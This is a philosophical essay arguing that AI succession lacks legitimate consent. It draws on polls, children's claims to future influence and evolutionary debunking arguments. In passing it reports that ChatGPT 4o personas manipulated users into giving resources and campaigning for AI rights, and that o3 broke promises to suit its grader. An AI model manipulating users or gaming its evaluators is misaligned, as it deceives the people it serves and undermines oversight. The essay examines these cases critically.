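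Using AI is poor evidence of tacit consent to being succeeded by it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 46% used AI tools at least weekly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users are worried about the technology. Some of them may use it only because their employer expects it.

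People can also expect something without agreeing to it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, but only 16% favoured developing it under current conditions. People who think protest is pointless may keep quiet without consenting. As with generational succession, nobody could escape AI succession by moving to another country.

Developers can't rely on hypothetical consent, the claim that people would agree if they understood how good their AI successors would be. Living people can answer questions about AI, so developers should ask them instead of guessing. Surgeons guess at a patient's wishes only when she can't answer, and if a competent patient refuses, they have to stop, even if the operation would have saved her.

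Rawls's method does not make the argument sound. Someone who did not know whether she would be one of ten billion people or one of a trillion AI systems might well choose AI rule. But the trillion systems will exist only if people decide to build them, so including them assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

People can also give actual consent for bad reasons. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older OpenAI model, persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, and it warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Courts can set aside a will if a carer pressured a dying man into signing it. A referendum on AI succession would deserve similar suspicion if AI systems had run the winning campaign.

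### What people answer when pollsters ask

Some campaigners want public consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until there is both broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon among the early signatories, and the AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

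The second condition means that expert approval would not be enough. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were OK (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement does not specify how much support counts as strong, or whose. Even if this condition were met, it would not authorise AI succession, because superintelligence would still have to be controllable. People who welcome a superintelligence that works for them might still refuse to be replaced by one.

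The institute released the Bryson Gillette survey to accompany the statement. Respondents had answered between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after reading a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included arguments on both sides. Their views on developing it were roughly as follows:

- never develop it: 30%
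- develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable: 34%
- somewhere in between: 16%
- develop it through normal business processes: 11%
- develop it as quickly as possible: 5%

The remaining 4% or so were in none of these groups. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the results showed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including people content to leave development to business. The 64% in the first two groups is a better measure of opposition.

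Among respondents, 65% thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The figure was 75% among those who knew most about what AI can do and 49% among those who knew least. But the knowledge test included whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had heard about its dangers were likely to score higher. The gap may therefore not mean that better-informed people are more opposed to being replaced.

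Some answers also conflict. Among respondents who worked in AI, the most popular approach was slow, heavily regulated development, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. People often agree with whatever statements they are shown in a survey, and most respondents had probably never considered these questions.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) came closer to asking about succession. In February 2026, 1,004 likely US voters chose between opposing statements. Of these voters, 77% preferred keeping AI under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop AI systems, while 11% preferred giving AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. By 69% to 9%, they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it had scientific and public support. But the institute campaigns on the issue, and it gave the other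 side a weak argument, since few defenders of AI succession want it for the sake of speed. Voters would have faced a harder choice if the alternative had been AI systems that made wiser decisions than people do.

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to a study described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

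However, most Americans do not want to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that they would rather slow its development. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, found majority support for measures to deploy AI safely, rather than for a ban or for leaving developers alone. All of these polls surveyed Americans, but about 96% of the people AI succession would affect live outside the United States.

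None of the polls asked whether people would accept AI systems as humanity's successors. The nearest evidence may come from research on extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each sample, 66% to 70% thought human extinction within a century would be bad, 6% to 10% thought it would be good, and the rest, more than a fifth, thought it would be neither.

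Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone painfully, so their answers may not apply to a gentle replacement. On average, though, they considered extinction bad even without suffering. Their main reasons included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. AI successors might preserve the progress, but that would not help future generations of humans.

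### Children who never get their turn

Suppose that AI systems take over most influence in 2040. A man who is 78 that year and dies at 80 loses his last two years of influence. His granddaughter, born in 2026, would reach voting age in 2044 and might live another 62 years. She may still be allowed to vote during that time, but her votes would never decide much.

For a grandfather whose influence is about to end anyway, losing it to AI could be nearly the same as losing it to later human generations. His granddaughter, however, would gain influence for decades under generational succession before losing any, and under AI succession she never gains it. The comparison leaves out what those later generations lose.

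This makes children third parties to any agreement between living adults and AI systems. Even if every adult consented, they would be giving away influence that their children expected to have. Habryka made a version of this objection in his exchange with Barnett. He argued that people inherit obligations from the past and are, in a sense, trading with later generations, so they have no right to trade away those generations' influence to AI.

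Government debt, which divided Jefferson and Madison, is an example of such a trade. Children who help to repay it can expect to inherit a country with roads and courts, and to vote on how it is run. If the adults gave control of the country to someone else, the children would still owe the debt but wouldn't get the control they expected in return.

Habryka thinks obligations to very distant generations are much weaker, because nobody borrows from people in the far future or coordinates with them. By his argument, today's children therefore have a stronger claim to protection than people in the year 3000. But adults in 2970 would have the same obligations to their own children, so each generation would have a reason to prevent the handover in its time.

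*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so AI succession would come about mainly through force or trickery, neither of which would make it legitimate. The findings about extinction fit the claim about what most people want, but parents' wishes can't settle the matter. Aristocrats also wanted their sons to inherit. Their wish was objectionable because a duke's son inherited power over other people, whereas most children today can expect only an equal share in governing themselves.

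The essay adds that going extinct would betray the ancestors who struggled and sacrificed to get humanity this far. This argument is less persuasive because, if Paine was right that the dead have no authority over the living, we are no more bound by our ancestors' hopes in deciding on AI succession than by their constitutions in deciding on reform. Children have a better claim to a say because they will have to live with the decision.

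Shiller's proposal for a gentle extinction partly avoids the objection. If everyone freely stopped having children, there would eventually be no human heirs to disinherit. But the choice would have to be nearly unanimous. If one couple in a thousand kept having children, those children would have as good a claim to a share of the future as anyone else, and would need enough land and energy to use it.

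### Whether anyone is owed the future

Defenders of AI succession can reply that no generation owns the future. Expecting an inheritance does not create a right to it, so a man who has counted on his aunt's money has no legal complaint if she leaves it to a hospital. Sutton also told Patel that most people have little influence to lose, since they don't decide who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He recommends that people concentrate on their own goals and families, and considers it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go their way, because others want different futures and will fight over them.

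An aunt can leave her money to a hospital because the money is hers, but a retiring senator can't leave her seat to anyone, and nobody can bequeath a neighbour's vote. The law limits even gifts of property. In France, a parent with one child may generally leave only half of the estate to other people. Adults might therefore be entitled to leave some of their savings to AI systems, if the law allowed it, but they can't give away their children's political rights, which belong to the children.

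People with little influence can also still have a right to it. One voter among 150 million will almost never decide an election, but a government that took away her vote would still wrong her. And if insisting on a particular future is aggressive, building systems that will decide the future for everyone is surely more aggressive than asking developers to wait.

The reply has more force if AI systems have moral claims of their own, because people can be wrong to refuse to share power. In 1959 about two-thirds of the Swiss men who took part in a referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 about two-thirds supported it. Women had just as good a claim in 1959, and the men's refusal did not make excluding them fair. If AI systems had a similar claim, human consent would not be the only thing that mattered. But Swiss men and their sons kept their votes, so the case is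 a precedent for sharing power with AI systems, not for giving them most of it.

### Better successors who arrive by force

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet approaching Earth and learn from intercepted messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander asks whether humans should defeat them if they could find a way, such as a microbe or a computer virus.

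Alexander thinks they should, and bets that even Larry Page would agree. He argues that this need not be prejudice against another species, since nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property override any claim the aliens have to superiority.

He adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. That makes the case easier than it needs to be, since a reader can side with humanity just because the aliens are wicked. Suppose instead that they are kinder than people, make better art, and plan to move everyone gently to comfortable reservations because they would look after the Earth better. People would still be entitled to resist, because being better at looking after the Earth would not give the aliens the right to take it.

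The example is an objection only to succession by force, though. Suppose the aliens landed unarmed, obeyed the law, and within a century had bought most of the land at the asking price. Every seller would have agreed. Gradual disempowerment could look much like this. Only people who had no say in the sales could complain, such as the sellers' children, who would grow up as the aliens' tenants.

Alexander says he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if it did not want to replace people by force. Sutton says change should be voluntary and not imposed, which he called "a very important point". His condition is stricter, because people can impose a change without violence. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because nobody can freely accept something they can't refuse. Sutton could answer that people can still choose how they take part, but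 that choice wouldn't make the succession itself voluntary, just as a dying woman's choice to spend her last weeks at home doesn't make her death voluntary.

Sutton's condition would require at least that people who refused AI succession could keep governing themselves. Amish farmers in Pennsylvania live largely by their own rules, but they rely on the surrounding country to respect their farms and their way of life. People who opted out of AI succession would depend on AI systems in the same way, with no higher authority to protect them.

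*The Memetics of AI Successionism* allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose, after careful thought, to hand over power to AI. Even then, the handover would be voluntary only for the people who chose it, unless their children could take the power back.

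## Why parents accept being surpassed, and whether evolution undermines that acceptance

Few parents would want to take power back from a grown child who uses it better than they did. Many are proud to be surpassed and see generational succession as more an achievement than a loss. Some defenders of AI succession hope that people will feel the same pride in AI systems. But if parents feel this pride because natural selection favoured parents who did, it may be poor evidence that being surpassed is good.

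### Pride and discomfort

In the Talmud, Rav Yossi bar Choni says that a person may envy anyone except his child or student. Ohr Somayach's commentary *Sanhedrin 100* explains that the exception for children comes from King David, who did not envy his son Solomon.

Recent research supports the view that parents enjoy their children's successes. In *Feeling pride and awe in parenthood*, Chee and colleagues (2025) had parents recall three experiences with their child from the past month: one ordinary, one that made them proud and one that filled them with awe. The 261 parents felt more satisfied with life and had fewer negative emotions after recalling pride or awe than after recalling the ordinary experience, according to PsyPost's *Feeling proud or awestruck by your child may boost your well-being*. But a parent can be proud of a toddler's first steps, so being proud of a child is not the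 same as being content to be surpassed.

Some parents want their child to outdo them. In *My Child Redeems My Broken Dreams*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2013) tested Freud's and Jung's idea that parents hope their children will achieve what they could not. They recruited 73 Dutch parents, 89% of them mothers, each with a child aged 8 to 15. The parents first chose a picture to show how far they saw the child as part of themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7. Next, 32 randomly chosen parents wrote about two ambitions they had failed to achieve, while the other 41 wrote about two that acquaintances had failed to achieve. All the parents then rated from 1 to 7 how much they hoped their child would fulfil the ambitions they themselves had not.

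On average, writing about their own failures made no difference. But among the parents who had done so, each extra point on the first scale went with a rating 0.67 points higher, whereas in the other group the two ratings were unrelated. Parents seem to pass on their lost ambitions mainly when they see the child as part of themselves and have just been reminded of what they missed. The study was small, and the average rating was 3.2, below the midpoint, so the typical parent did not particularly hope the child would fulfill those ambitions. Parents might also feel differently if that hope came true, which the study did not measure.

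The University of Michigan's *Daughters more successful but less happy* (2001) describes a study in which the sociologist Deborah Carr asked 611 mothers who had finished secondary school in Wisconsin in 1957 to think back to when they were their daughter's present age. About 64% said they had been doing worse at work than their daughter was now, 25% about the same and 11% better. To Carr's surprise, the mothers who ranked themselves lower did not have lower self-esteem.

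The 16 mothers who were interviewed praised their daughters' degrees and careers, but few thought their daughters' lives were better than their own had been, citing stress, troublesome stepchildren and the lack of a husband. Some of them may have been at ease because they believed their daughters had surpassed them only in something less important.

Other parents seem to mind more. *Pathways through challenge* (Ryff, Singer and Seltzer, 2009) describes a study of middle-aged parents whose children were 27 on average. Parents whose children had turned out well had higher well-being, especially if the children were happy, self-confident and well liked. But well-being was lower among parents who thought a child had done better than they had, though the researchers had expected it to be higher. When children had overtaken their mothers in education or jobs, more educated mothers felt better about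 themselves and less educated mothers felt worse.

The comparison about happiness is hard to interpret because a father who says his son is better adjusted than he is has already partly admitted to being unhappy. The result for mothers' education is more informative. A mother who had the chance to go to college can enjoy her daughter's doctorate, but it may remind a mother who never had that chance of what she missed. If people react to AI in the same way, those who already feel they have had a fair chance will find it easiest to accept being surpassed.

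People have more mixed feelings about being outdone by a partner. In one of five experiments by Ratliff and Oishi (2013), described in HealthDay's *In showdowns between sexes, male ego bruises easily*, people were told that their partner had scored in the top or bottom 12% of university students. The news did not change how people said they felt about themselves, but men scored lower on a test of unconscious self-esteem if their partner had done well. The last two experiments, with 657 Americans, had the same result for men, but women's scores did not fall, according to EHS Today's *Success of wives or girlfriends can be a blow to men's self-esteem*. Yet Thai, Lockwood and colleagues, in *Being better than you is better for us*, cite a growing literature in which people respond better to being outperformed by a partner than to outperforming one.

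Envy is the normal reaction to being surpassed by a rival. Hill and Buss (2006) propose that it evolved to alert people to rivals' advantages and make them want the same ones. None of these researchers asked the same people about a child, a partner and a rival, so the contrast is only approximate. But parents do seem unusually willing to be surpassed by their children, even if some find it painful.

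### Why selection would favour giving way to one's children

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at some cost to oneself. Let *B* be the benefit to the relative and *C* the cost to the helper, both measured in expected offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry a copy of one of the helper's genes. A gene for helping spreads if *rB* > *C*. For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1:

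- own child (*r* = 0.5): 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping
- grandchild or niece (*r* = 0.25): 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so it does not
- unrelated AI system (*r* = 0): 0 × 3 = 0, so it does not

Hanson would dispute the last figure because he counts culture as genes and AI systems as descendants. But Hamilton's rule is about genes in the ordinary sense, and AI systems have none.

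A parent often loses nothing by being surpassed. If a daughter earns more than her mother ever did, *C* is zero, and any benefit to the daughter satisfies Hamilton's rule. When a parent does give something up, *C* tends to fall with age, since a woman of 70 will have no more children even if she keeps the farm. An unrelated rival's success is different, because *r* is zero and the rival may win a field or husband that the woman wanted for herself.

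Some evidence fits this account. *Relatives with lower paternity uncertainty are perceived as kinder* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on a large study in which people rated family members as kinder when their biological relationship was more certain. Fatherhood is less certain than motherhood, so the relationship is more certain for relatives on the mother's side. But those relatives may also be rated as kinder because they see more of the children.

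*Sons win, daughters fit in* found that parents who read short imaginary stories were happiest when their child did as well as another child, not better. Mothers in particular expected other parents to be jealous or hurt if their daughter won. This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, which predicts that parents most enjoy seeing their child beat other people's children. An evolutionary psychologist can explain this too, because a family's reputation affects its children's prospects. But if the theory can explain either result, neither supports it much.

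Parents also love children without checking whether they are genetically related. Selection can work only through feelings that respond to cues, such as having cared for a child since infancy, which explains why adoptive parents can be as proud as any others although their relatedness to the child, *r*, is about zero. The same cues can mislead. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has thrown the warbler's own eggs out of the nest and grown to several times the warbler's size. Similarly, an AI system that seemed childlike and grateful might arouse parental feelings in people whether or not it was safe to let it surpass them.

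Even for real children, selection favours only limited generosity. In *Parent–Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another six months of breastfeeding would benefit a toddler by 3 units and harm a future sibling by 4. The mother loses, because both children count equally for her. The toddler gains, because 4 units of harm to a full sibling count as only 2 for the toddler. Selection therefore favours a mother who stops once the harm exceeds 3, and a toddler who protests until it exceeds 6.

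Trivers thought the conflict extended well beyond milk, to how much parents teach children to share and how far children believe what they are taught. Parents may be glad to see a child prosper and still resist if the child takes too much or too soon. David, who did not envy Solomon, sent an army against another son, Absalom, who tried to seize the throne while David was still king. He wept when Absalom was killed, but kept the throne. So even if people came to love AI systems as their children, they would not have to let those systems take over.

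### Whether parents' ease is evidence of anything

Debunking arguments are meant to show that a belief loses support because its cause had nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce gives the example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief is true, but someone who learns that she holds it only because of the pill has no good reason for it, and she should stop being confident until she has checked a history book.

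Guy Kahane set out the form of such arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Simplified, it is:

1. Evolution explains why people hold a certain belief.
2. Evolution would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, unless something else supports the belief, it is unjustified.

Evolution may explain why people believe it is good, or at least acceptable, for children to surpass their parents. Parents who helped their children get ahead left more descendants than parents who held them back, and this would have been so even if being surpassed were a terrible misfortune. If this argument works, nearly everyone's comfort with generational succession is no evidence that succession is acceptable.

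That would damage the case for accepting AI successors more than the case against it. The parity claim could still hold, but anyone who uses it to reassure people would need support for generational succession other than how people feel about it.

Hamilton's rule explains only a small part of what people accept, though. Someone who dies in a country of 60 million leaves it mostly to other people's children, and her relatedness to a typical child among them is zero, as it is to an AI system. She may still be content for them to vote, run the hospitals and inherit the land. Childless people accept this too, and according to Rav Yossi, a teacher does not envy a student. Evolution may have contributed to these attitudes in other ways, for example by favouring people who cooperated with their neighbours.

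People already accept millions of unrelated successors, so they can't dismiss AI successors merely for being unrelated to them. A defender of AI also can't attribute all resistance to a bias towards genetic relatives, because that bias would apply just as much to the neighbours' children.

Some reasons for accepting generational succession do not depend on parental feeling. Grown children have their own claim to run their lives, and a rule that gives every generation a turn benefits nearly everyone. A parent can still check these reasons after learning that her acceptance came from evolution.

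### Whether fear of AI is evidence of anything

Hanson uses evolution to argue against people who resist AI, tracing their alarm to an evolved fear of strange and powerful outsiders. In Quillette, he suggests that recent progress triggered this fear by making human-level AI seem real, which would explain why people now compare it to an alien invasion. If he is right, people would probably feel this alarm even if AI were harmless.

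This argument has some merit. For people who lived in small groups, running from a harmless stranger was usually a much less harmful mistake than trusting a dangerous one, so selection would have favoured fearing too many strangers. Suppose that one stranger in ten is dangerous, and that people feel afraid of 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. Someone who feels afraid of a stranger should then raise her estimate of the chance that the stranger is dangerous from 10% to only about 14%.

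The evolutionary debunking argument is weaker against fear of strangers than against parents' ease about being surpassed by their children. Whether a stranger is dangerous is a matter of fact that affected survival. People who could not tell dangerous strangers from harmless ones at all were more likely to be killed, so selection had some tendency to make the fear accurate. It had no similar tendency to correct parents' beliefs about whether being surpassed is good, because parents who were wrong about that left just as many descendants.

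Any accuracy this fear has comes from dealing with people and other animals. A chatbot has no face, carries no weapon and is usually polite, so instinct might make people too relaxed about AI rather than too afraid. Either way, the sensible response is to look at other evidence. For example, the experiments in which OpenAI's o3 broke promises to suit its grader would be just as worrying to someone who had never feared a stranger.

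### Preferring one's own kind

A defender of AI succession might use debunking more ambitiously. Suppose people preferred human descendants even to AI systems that would live just as well and treat the living just as kindly. These people would have to say that it matters in itself that successors are our own kind, and the defender could call that belief an evolved bias like any other.

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a general argument of this sort in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). To the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, it seemed rational to put one's own good first but equally rational to give everyone's good the same weight, and he could find no way to decide between the two. De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that evolution settles the question. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their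 kin, which makes those intuitions suspect. It is much harder to explain by selection why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own, so that principle is more likely to come from reason.

Impartial reasoning supports a good deal of parental favouritism, because children generally do better with adults who love them in particular. But on this view the favouritism is justified by its results, and a preference for human successors would have to be justified by its results too.

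Kahane objected in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the evolutionary argument against partiality also undermines utilitarianism. The principle that everyone's good counts equally does not specify what is good. Utilitarians usually answer that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but evolution explains those beliefs at least as easily as it explains love of kin, since animals that minded pain were more likely to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, impartial benevolence has nothing left to promote. A utilitarian can reply that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, not by trusting an instinct about it. That is plausible for one's own pain, but someone might similarly say that parents learn the value of loving a daughter by loving her.

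Sharon Street had already drawn a broader conclusion in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against the view that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. If evolution shaped people's values independently of such truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those values were correct. She compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She considers the alternative, that evolution led people to the truth because knowing it helped them survive, a poor scientific explanation. She finds it simpler to say that caring for one's children helped people leave descendants, whether or not there was any truth to discover.

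Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of beings who value things, not that nothing matters. If she is right, people's love for their own kind does not have to match any independent truth about value, so its evolutionary origin does not discredit it. If she is wrong about value but right that evolved attitudes would match independent truths only by coincidence, nearly everything people care about is in doubt, including the belief that happy AI lives are worth creating, on which Shiller's case for making way depends. A debunking argument that discredits only the preference for human successors has to avoid both results, and so far only something like de Lazari-Radek and Singer's proposal would do that.

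Panickssery defends partiality without relying on a theory of value. She agrees that biology gave her a preference for her own kind, and she does not claim that this preference reflects a moral truth. She also agrees that a moral theory in which only biological humans matter would be hard to justify. But she would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same way about humanity. She asks strangers only to agree that everyone may prefer their own family.

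Debunking arguments have little effect on this position because they apply to beliefs, and the position rests on a preference, which can't be false. A man who learns that he loves his brother mainly because of their genes and shared childhood has no reason to stop. But unlike a moral argument, her position can't show that someone who feels no attachment to humanity, such as the researcher who thought it would be okay if no humans survived, has made a mistake.

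An inborn preference also isn't automatically worth keeping. Many people have a strong urge to hurt those who cross them, and most of them try to suppress it. On reflection, people usually endorse their love of family but often reject hatred of foreigners, although both may come from the same evolutionary history. A preference for human beings could resemble either. It resembles love of family when a couple would rather have a child than pay for a new AI system, and hatred of foreigners when someone is happy to torment an AI system that can suffer. People can reasonably act on this preference when they decide who should exist and inherit the Earth, but it does not excuse cruelty to whoever already exists.

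### What natural selection "approves"

Another argument in Hanson's essay uses evolution as a standard for judging feelings rather than as a reason to doubt them. He writes that "natural selection just does not approve" of people favouring their own generation over future ones, and that an instinct to fight one's descendants because they are strange is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

Natural selection is the process by which some creatures leave more descendants than others, and it involves no approval. Put literally, Hanson's point is that creatures that helped their descendants tended to have more of them, and nothing follows from this about what anyone should do. If success in selection were a standard of conduct, it would count against a man who stays at home with his two adopted children when he could father hundreds by donating to sperm banks, yet he makes no mistake. Male lions that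 take over a pride often kill the cubs of the males they drove out, and the same standard would count in their favour because they leave more descendants as a result.

Hanson could reply that he is only advising people who already want their descendants to flourish. But most of those people are thinking of their children and grandchildren, and his advice applies to AI systems only because he defines "descendant" much more broadly. *Are AIs really our descendants?* also points out that selection does not favour indulging every kind of descendant.

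Selection also can't serve as a standard for deciding in advance what to do, because it favours whatever turns out to last. It would have favoured AI systems if they replaced people and spread across the galaxy, but it would also have favoured people's fear of AI if that fear made them stop building it and their descendants survived for a million years.
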